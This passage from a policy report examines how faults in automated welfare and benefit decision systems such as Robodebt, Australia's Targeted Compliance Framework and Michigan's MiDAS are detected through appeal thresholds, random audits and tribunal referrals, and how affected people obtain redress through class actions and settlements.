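A month with 22 reversals is therefore unremarkable. The table compares two possible thresholds, about two and three standard deviations above the expected number. It assumes that the agency monitors 40 rules of this size every month, and that a new fault raises the share of successful appeals to 50 per cent.

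| Threshold | Chance of reaching it with no new fault | False alarms a year across 40 rules | Chance of catching the new fault in its first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 reversals | 2.0% | 9 | 88% |
| 29 reversals | 0.2% | 1 | 65% |

The agency can use both. At 26 reversals, staff who do not run the software examine the files. At 29, the rule halts automatically, and someone outside the team that runs it must approve the restart.

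When few people appeal, faults go uncorrected and are also harder to detect. If the same rule produced only 10 appeals a month, an equally strict threshold would be 8 reversals, and the agency would have only a 5 per cent chance of catching the fault in any one month. It should also add up the results over longer periods. After six months it would have 60 appeals and could apply the thresholds in the table, but the rule would have been harming people all that time.

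A threshold based on past results also misses faults that were there from the start. Robodebt, for example, had no sound period to compare with. New rules therefore need a fixed upper limit. Even one ruling that a rule is unlawful should trigger an immediate decision on whether to halt the rule.

The percentage of successful appeals can also be misleading. If people used AI tools to file another 60 unfounded appeals, the success rate would fall from 50 per cent (30 out of 60) to 25 per cent (30 out of 120), which is below the normal rate. The agency can guard against this by also tracking reversals per 1,000 decisions.

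### Faults that appeals do not reveal

Some software affects people without making a decision they can appeal. Australia's Job Seeker Classification Instrument uses a secret statistical formula to assign unemployed people to different levels of support. The result affects how easily they can meet the conditions for their benefit. But according to Carney, it does not count as a final decision that a tribunal can review, and there is no data on the formula's accuracy. In May 2026 the government announced it would replace the instrument. Carney would not extend individual appeals to tools that select people for fraud investigations, since selection by itself does no more harm than an investigator's choice of files. But he wants regulators to check these tools for bias.

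People also have little reason to appeal against errors in their favour, although an overpayment can grow for years and then become a debt. The person affected cannot spot some legal errors because every fact in the decision letter is true.

Random samples of unappealed decisions can find such faults. The sample that an agency draws to estimate take-up can serve both purposes if reviewers record the cause of each error. If a fault affects a share *q* of decisions, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one affected case is:

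chance = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

A random sample of 300 decisions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one affected by a fault that occurs in 1 per cent of decisions, but only a 26 per cent chance if the fault occurs in 0.1 per cent. An agency should therefore sample the decisions made under each rule separately, because a fault that is rare across the whole system may affect every decision under a rarely used rule.

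Reviewers also have to check each decision against the current law. If they check only that the software followed its specification, they will approve decisions made under an outdated specification.

Random audits are an established form of quality assurance, on which Carney cites *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a 2021 study by Daniel Ho, David Marcus and Gerald Ray. Carney accepts that an agency's own checks can detect the largest number and widest range of problems, but doubts that a bureaucracy under pressure to save money will correct what it finds. He therefore thinks that internal checks also need regular outside audits.

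### The Australian tribunal's new powers

Australia replaced the tribunal that heard the Robodebt appeals with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal's *Systemic issues notices* defines a systemic issue as a problem in government decisions that appears across many of the tribunal's cases. The senior members who lead each area of the tribunal's work must report such issues to its president. The president can notify ministers, agencies and the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body that can open an inquiry. The department concerned then has three months to tell the council what it has done. But as Carney points out, nothing guarantees that the department will meet the deadline or fix the problem.

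The tribunal can also publish anonymised versions of rulings that would once have stayed private. According to Carney's figures, it had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July 2025. It had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June, so outsiders could read roughly one in forty. Second-tier hearings in these cases used to be public but are now private, so publication depends on the tribunal choosing to use its power.

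The first referral concerned income apportionment, the way earnings are divided between benefit periods. When someone's pay fortnight overlapped two benefit fortnights, the agency's computers applied the law incorrectly. The errors in each fortnight were often small, but they added up to at least 100,000 overpayments and underpayments. A monitoring system that ignored small sums would have missed them.

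In 2024 a senior panel of the old tribunal ruled on how the law should apply. The Department of Social Services declined to follow the ruling while it appealed, but suspended recovery of the affected debts. The tribunal's president, Justice Emilios Kyrou, regarded this as a wider problem. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2024*, he asked whether agencies should apply the tribunal's reading of a law to later cases unless that reading is overturned (Kyrou, 2024).

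The council considered the responses to the notice and decided not to hold an inquiry, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 31 March 2025* (2025). In May it chose instead to write a statement on how agencies should implement rulings. It hoped to publish the statement in February 2026, but its *Meeting of ARC 25 May 2026* (2026) records that members were still discussing how to finalise it.

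The courts later gave the department some support. The Federal Court disagreed with the tribunal in 2025, and the High Court dismissed an appeal against its judgment in 2026. If the department had recalculated every case as the tribunal directed, it might have had to do the work again. Suspending the debts while it appealed avoided that risk and protected people whose debts came from the error, but people who had been underpaid still had to wait.

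A second notice, in September 2025, shows how much one appeal can reveal. The tax office (ATO) automatically used people's tax refunds to pay off their family benefit debts. Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* reports that in the McNair case, the tribunal found that this process ignored people's circumstances, including repayment plans they had already agreed to. Their tax notices did not mention that the tax office could reverse the deduction. By May 2026, an inquiry into the recovery of these debts was on the council's agenda. However, the tax office said in a 2025 statement that it had been working on the problem since May 2024, so the repair began before the referral.

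The president had issued only these two notices by July 2026, according to Kyrou (2026). The tribunal can evidently recognise a shared fault when a case reveals it, but its powers do not help when no such case arrives or when members see nothing unusual in the cases they hear.

### When the law changed and the software did not

Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has given penalty points to unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefit, such as taking part in required activities. Until April 2022, the law required payments to be cancelled in certain cases of persistent failure. An amendment then made cancellation discretionary, so someone had to consider whether it was appropriate, but the software continued to cancel payments automatically.

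The Targeted Compliance Framework unlawfully cancelled at least 964 payments between April 2022 and July 2024, according to the Brotherhood of St. Laurence's *Urgent employment services reform needed to address compliance failings* (2025). Another 45 people lost their payments through further errors after the government introduced a pause. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that automatic cancellation was likely to have a "profound, if not catastrophic" effect on these people.

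Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected nor referred this fault. The old tribunal had most of the opportunity to do so, because the new one opened only after the first pause. But the old tribunal may have seen hardly any of the cases. If cancellations had reached it as rarely as Robodebt debts did, 964 cancellations would probably have produced at most one case. At twenty times that rate, it would have heard about ten cases in more than two years.

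Those ten people might not have known what to complain about. A man who had missed his appointments could check every fact in his letter and find no mistake unless he knew that the law now required someone to consider his circumstances. A tribunal member could have restored his payment without realising that the software never took such circumstances into account.

A random check could have found the fault quickly, because it affected every cancellation under the amended provision. A reviewer would only have had to compare one of the 964 files with the current text of the law.

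The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which runs the framework, recognised the problem itself but took ten months to pause the cancellations, according to Carney's account of the Ombudsman's findings. Detection needed to be backed by a rule requiring the department to halt cancellations as soon as it suspected they were unlawful, which would have protected people during those months.

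The department later paused other penalties and released an independent review of the framework's law, business rules and software. *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that the review found that the system was almost entirely automated and had many defects. It compared the framework with those of New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, none of which was highly automated.

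According to Carney, the department promised in December 2025 that public servants would again be involved in all decisions to penalise people under the framework. The department's secretary has since described a narrower commitment. *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (Duggan, 2026) refers to human involvement in "key parts" of the process and discretion "where required by law".

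Two parts of the framework resumed on 26 October 2026. The department (DEWR) can again suspend payments to people who refuse suitable work, and cancel payments to people who do not reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to. It expects the other paused penalties to return in early 2027. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department said it was making the necessary changes to its software, guidance and training.

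Campaigners remain unconvinced. According to the Antipoverty Centre (2026), in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the rules covered by the October announcement produced more than 80,000 cancellations in the year before the pause. The group says the resumed cancellations can happen without human oversight. If so, people who lose their payments this way must again rely mainly on appeals. A law passed in 2022 required the department to adopt a framework of digital protections, but the department was still consulting on a draft in September 2026.

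### The case for a standing auditor

Carney calls the tribunal reforms "necessary, but quite insufficient" for correcting systemic error, because so few wrong decisions reach review. He favours a regulator with enforcement powers that looks for harm without waiting for complaints. He also discusses a proposal by the legal scholars Benedict Sheehy and Yee-Fui Ng for a body that would review individual cases and continuously monitor the software. The body would apply something like Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

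To deal with the failures described here, such an auditor would need to compare the software with the law whenever either changed, draw its own random samples and have the power to halt a rule. It would also need direct access to the agency's records, because officials misled the Ombudsman about Robodebt. The independent review of the Targeted Compliance Framework made much of this comparison, but only after years of unlawful cancellations, whereas a permanent body could have started in April 2022.

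An auditor could still fail, as the Ombudsman did with Robodebt, if it was reluctant to confront a government counting on the savings. Publishing its samples and findings would make that reluctance easier to see. Thresholds that automatically suspend a rule would also help, because stopping the rule would not depend on officials' courage, and they would have to justify restarting it.

Appeals would still be necessary even with an auditor. An auditor who tested whether the tax office deducted the correct sums might never have asked what happened to a family with an agreed repayment plan, and that question reached the tribunal only through an appeal.

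Australia had no such auditor by mid-2026. Three years earlier, the Royal Commission had recommended that the government consider one. In July 2026, ministers promised a framework to regulate automated decisions by federal agencies, but Carney was not optimistic because the promise had too little detail. The government had also set up an AI Safety Institute that year, but its enforcement powers were unclear.

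## Class actions and other collective redress for system-wide errors

Stopping a faulty rule prevents new harm, but the people already harmed still need their money back, and most of them will not have appealed. Collective redress gives many people a remedy at once, through a single court case or a compensation scheme.

### Why a shared fault suits a group claim

Suppose the rule that matched wages by name and date of birth wrongly cut 5,000 people's benefits by £200 a month for six months, so that each person lost £1,200. If it costs £600,000 to prove the rule unlawful, nobody would pay that to recover £1,200, but it is a tenth of the £6 million they lost together. The main legal question, whether the agency may attribute wages to someone on a name and date of birth alone, has the same answer for everyone. The further losses differ, since one claimant may have borrowed from her sister while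 another lost her flat.

A test case is one person's dispute that raises a question many others share. The ruling decides only that person's case, though it may lead the agency to treat the others the same way. A class action decides a group's claims in one proceeding. An opt-out class action covers everyone who fits the group's definition unless they leave, while an opt-in one covers only people who join. In a representative action, a person or organisation sues on behalf of others. In Europe, the claimant is often a consumer association that has suffered no harm itself.

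If only 500 of the 5,000 people joined an opt-in case, their combined claim would be £600,000, and legal costs would take all of it. If 2 per cent left an opt-out case, the other 4,900 would claim £5.88 million and keep £5.28 million after costs. People who did not answer the agency's letter probably won't answer a lawyer's either, so an opt-out case is much better for those who never appealed.

### Amato and the first Robodebt settlement

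In June 2019 Victoria Legal Aid brought a test case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a Robodebt. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded on 25 November that it had acted unlawfully in averaging her income, adding a 10 per cent penalty and seizing the refund. The Federal Court made orders by consent two days later. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) reports that the government had already returned the refund and that it agreed to pay A$92 in interest.

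The case took about five months and needed no full hearing. The week before the orders, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averaged tax data alone. But the orders covered only Amato's debt and gave nobody else any money.

Katherine Prygodicz and five others started an opt-out class action on 19 November 2019. They argued that the government had no right to keep the money it had collected and had been negligent. In May 2020 the government announced that it would cancel the averaged debts and refund what people had paid. It later agreed to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs. The judge approved the settlement in June 2021 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021).

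The group had about 648,000 members. About 394,000 shared the money, according to how much the government had taken and how long it had kept it, without having to register. Another 202,000 or so received nothing and lost the right to bring related claims. Their debts were based mostly on payslips and bank statements they had supplied after receiving a Robodebt letter, and Murphy thought their claims would probably fail at trial. The remaining 52,000 or so had debts based on averaged income but had paid nothing towards them, so they also received no money. Murphy let the 680 people who had objected leave the case and keep their right to sue.

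### The second settlement

In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, including many that the government had not disclosed in the class action. In September 2024 two group members, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, applied to appeal out of time against the 2021 approval. They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully and would probably cause harm, or were recklessly indifferent to both.

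No court decided that appeal because the parties settled after mediation in July 2025, a month before the hearing was due. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge, Beach (2026), set aside the 2021 orders and approved the new agreement on 23 June 2026. The government will pay A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for running the scheme. People can keep what they received from the first settlement.

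Someone who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving loss. People who never paid, or who turned out to owe at least as much as the government recovered, can take A$1,000 if they show the debt caused them loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, under which they can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness and up to A$20,000 for other non-financial harm, with no cap on aggravated damages. Those close to someone who died can claim for their own psychiatric illness if the debt contributed materially to the death. People whose debts did not rest on averaging still get nothing.

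According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, the fixed payments will run from October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments will follow in mid-2028. Some people will therefore have waited up to 13 years from the start of the scheme.

### What each person receives

The headline figures combine refunds and cancelled debts, which only return people to the financial position they should have been in, with compensation for the harm they suffered before the error was corrected.

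| | Total | People | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid debts cancelled | A$1,012m | – | – |
| Money refunded | A$751m | 381,000 | A$1,971 |
| First settlement, after A$8.4m in legal costs | A$103.6m | 394,000 | A$263 |
| Second settlement, after deductions | A$439.7m | 125,000 | A$3,518 |

The last row takes its number of recipients from AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. It also deducts A$35 million for the company that funded the case and A$300,000 for the lead claimants and the barristers who scrutinised the settlement for the court. Beach puts registrations at about 116,000, and using that figure would raise the average to A$3,790. The first settlement's average is slightly too high because the cost of distributing the money also came out of the A$112 million.

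Few people will receive the average, because the fixed payments are no more than half of it and some individual awards will be many times larger. Any compensation left over goes back to the government. The government pays separately to run the second scheme, which could cost another A$480 for each of the 125,000 recipients.

Compensation can also reduce a person's benefits if the agency counts it as income. Parliament passed a bill on the treatment of these payments in September 2026, according to OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026). AAP News reports that the planned law would exempt the payments from tax and income tests.

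### Michigan reopened the files and was also sued

Michigan corrected far more cases by reopening its own files than through its courts. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of MiDAS, the state's unemployment fraud software, found that 93 per cent of the findings it checked were wrong. That review covered 22,427 of about 53,600 cases, according to the Associated Press (2017).

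The agency then reopened every case in which someone had received a fraud penalty and not appealed, 62,784 in all. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results behind the error rates of 85 and 44 per cent mentioned earlier, which come to about 44,100 reversals. Appeals had resolved only 4,955 cases. Even if every one of those appeals was well founded, take-up was no higher than:

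4,955 ÷ (4,955 + 44,100) ≈ 10%

Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency says that most people whose cases were reversed had received benefits they were not entitled to, but had not intended fraud.

Many of the mistakes had a common cause. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports 6,872 reversals among cases in which staff had some involvement. In 72 per cent of these reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual ones. By February 2019 the state had refunded US$20.8 million to nearly 40,000 people, an average of about US$520 each. About 500 people had not claimed their refunds, according to the State of Michigan's *State seeks help to reach those due unemployment insurance fraud refunds* (2019).

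The refunds did not compensate people for the harm they suffered while the agency had their money. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed US$19,910. He challenged the decision on time, but the agency took his tax refund while the challenge was pending. In September 2015 it declared its decisions void, and it later returned the money. Bauserman and others brought a class action in 2015, arguing that the agency had violated the state constitution by taking property without proper notice or a hearing.

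The claimants spent most of the next seven years arguing over whether they could sue. A court dismissed the case in 2017, ruling that they had filed too late. The Michigan Supreme Court revived it in 2019, ruling that the six-month deadline ran from the day the agency first took someone's property (*Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*, 2022). That saved Bauserman's claim but not another named claimant's, and the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) acknowledges that the ruling reduced the number of people eligible for payment. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that the claimants could seek damages from the state.

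Three months later, the state agreed to pay US$20 million. A judge gave final approval on 29 January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that about 3,200 people were to share the money, which is an average of about US$6,250 each before legal fees. Their lawyer said all of them would recover more than they had lost. But the refunds had reached about twelve times as many people years earlier.

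### A claim against a private insurer

The families of two patients who had died filed a class action in Minnesota in November 2023 against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer. They allege that the company used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long Medicare Advantage patients would need nursing care after leaving hospital, and stopped paying near the predicted date regardless of what the patients' doctors said. UnitedHealth says the tool helps to plan care and does not make coverage decisions.

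The complaint alleges that more than 90 per cent of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, and that the company relied on only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealing. The reversal rate covers only appealed refusals, so it cannot establish the algorithm's error rate. Across Medicare Advantage, people appealed 11.5 per cent of prior authorization refusals in 2024, far above the alleged 0.2 per cent, though the two figures may not cover the same kinds of decision.

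In February 2025 the court dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but let the breach of contract claims continue. It also excused the families from completing Medicare's own appeal process before suing. A rule that people must first use every internal appeal would exclude nearly everyone a group claim is supposed to help. The court did not decide whether the algorithm had determined anyone's care or whether the case could proceed as a class action.

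### Group claims in Europe

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, requires every member state to let approved organisations sue businesses on behalf of consumers. It covers breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR. Each country decides whether people in a claim for compensation must opt in or can be included automatically, but people living in another country must always opt in. The directive could help loan applicants whom a bank's software wrongly rejected, but it does not normally help people whose benefits a public agency has cut, because it covers only consumers' disputes with businesses.

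Article 80 of the GDPR also applies to public agencies. It lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or go to court for them, and to claim compensation if national law allows. Countries may also let organisations act without authorisation, for example to try to stop an unlawful matching rule, but an organisation still needs people's authorisation to claim compensation for them under this article.

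Dutch law is more generous. Since 2020, a foundation or association has been able to claim damages for a whole group, including from the state. Group members living in the Netherlands are included unless they opt out. However, Dutch civil courts generally treat an official decision as lawful if the person could have appealed against it but did not, which can defeat that person's claim for damages.

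Many countries have no class procedure for challenging public decisions. German administrative and social courts can try a few test cases first when more than 20 lawsuits concern the same official measure, but this helps only people who have already sued. In England, anyone with a sufficient interest can ask for judicial review of a benefits rule, and a ruling against the rule affects everyone's future payments. But section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents other claimants from using the ruling to obtain arrears for the period before it. If one claimant proved in court that a rule had left thousands of people underpaid for three years, most of the others could lose the arrears because they had not appealed.

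### Correction without a lawsuit

A government that accepts it was wrong can correct its errors without waiting for a judgment. It can reopen every file, as Michigan did, or use a statute, as Britain did in 2024 when Parliament quashed convictions based on the Horizon accounting system. Statutes are most useful where ordinary appeals would require each person to prove the same fault again.

Reopening works best where the agency's records show both the mistake and the loss. The agency can calculate arrears and interest from a claimant's file, but the file does not show whether she borrowed at 40 per cent interest or became ill.

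A flat payment avoids some of that work. In December 2020 the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it had wronged over childcare benefit. The sum was too much for some parents and far too little for others, and the individual assessments for those with larger losses have taken years. A good scheme would still start with a flat payment, because it gives people money before anyone has to examine their circumstances. Robodebt's second settlement similarly uses fixed payments.

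Voluntary correction may also depend on outside pressure. The Australian government announced the Robodebt refunds only after the Amato orders and the start of the class action. In Michigan, Congressman Sander Levin had publicly demanded a review of all the automated fraud cases.

### Fees, barriers and weak deterrence

Group claims need someone to pay for them in advance. Omni Bridgeway, which funded the attempt to reopen the Robodebt settlement, asked for 15 per cent of the compensation, or A$71.25 million. It had paid or become liable for about A$5.9 million by May 2026. Beach allowed it A$35 million, but accepted that without Omni Bridgeway the group would probably have received nothing beyond the first settlement. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that the funder is challenging that decision. If it won the full amount, the average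 compensation payment would fall by A$290.

Private organisations can often keep group claims out of court. Many American lenders and employers use contract clauses that require each person to go to arbitration alone, and the US Supreme Court has generally enforced these clauses since 2011. An organisation that wants to rely on appeals instead of routine human review should not use such a clause, because the clause would remove the main remedy for faults its appeals process misses.

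Public agencies may have immunity. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan* notes that the state's courts reject immunity as a defence to claims like Bauserman's. But the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022) says the US Supreme Court had just made it almost impossible to claim damages directly under the federal constitution. People harmed by the same software in another state might get only a court order for the agency to stop using it.

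Settlements also leave blame undecided. The Australian government settled in 2021 without admitting liability, although it had already conceded that averaging had no proper legal basis. The new claim alleged misfeasance by five senior officials, and the 2026 settlement ended the case before any court ruled on the allegation.

The threat of a lawsuit may do little to deter an agency if taxpayers pay. Beach observed that ministers and departments were "insulated and detached from the consequences" of the risks they took with Robodebt. In Michigan, the Legislature set aside the US$20 million, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then had to settle another class action for US$55 million, which a judge approved in May 2025, according to Ferguson's *Mich. Judge Gives Final OK To $55M Pandemic Aid Deal* (2025).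 Workers had been ordered to repay benefits before the agency dealt with their protests and appeals, according to the agency's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024). Something similar had happened to Bauserman.

Lawsuits can still change what an agency does. A separate federal case in Michigan ended in 2017 with a binding agreement to end fully automated fraud findings, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). The agency had already stopped the practice in August 2015, so the agreement mainly made it harder to resume.

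### Whether redress can make up for low take-up

Collective redress can reach people whom appeals miss. About one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, while the first settlement paid 394,000 people. But it reaches them only if they do not have to ask to be included. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned people that they had to register for the second settlement or lose their right to claim compensation. Only 34.4 per cent of the group registered. One objector pointed out that many group members were vulnerable and unlikely to realise they had to register, since they had not needed to the first time.

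Beach considered the rate "neither impressively high nor troublingly low" and thought registration reasonable in such a complicated settlement. Registration makes sense for individual assessments, which depend on facts only the claimant knows. It is harder to justify for the A$1,750 payment, because government records show who repaid an averaged debt. But paying that sum to all 381,000 people who had money taken would cost about A$667 million, far more than the A$439.7 million in the fund. Dividing the fund equally among them would give each about A$1,150 and leave nothing for individual assessments, so the larger payments are possible only because most people did not register.

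Collective redress cannot replace appeals for isolated mistakes. If software makes 5,000 errors for 5,000 different reasons, there is no common question for a court to decide. Even a shared fault may stay hidden until someone like Amato contests a decision, so a group claim often needs a few successful appeals before it can begin. Collective redress also almost always comes too late to prevent the harm, and a payment in 2028 cannot give a woman back the flat she lost in 2016.

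For an organisation that relies on appeals, collective redress should be a last resort, and the law can make it less necessary. Once a court or auditor confirms a shared fault, the law can require the organisation to reopen every affected file and pay refunds and interest without waiting for people to apply. The law should also change the deadlines for lawsuits. Michigan's six-month deadline began when the agency took someone's money, when hardly anyone could have known that the software was at fault. If the deadline began only when the organisation told people about the fault, the organisation would have a reason to tell them promptly.
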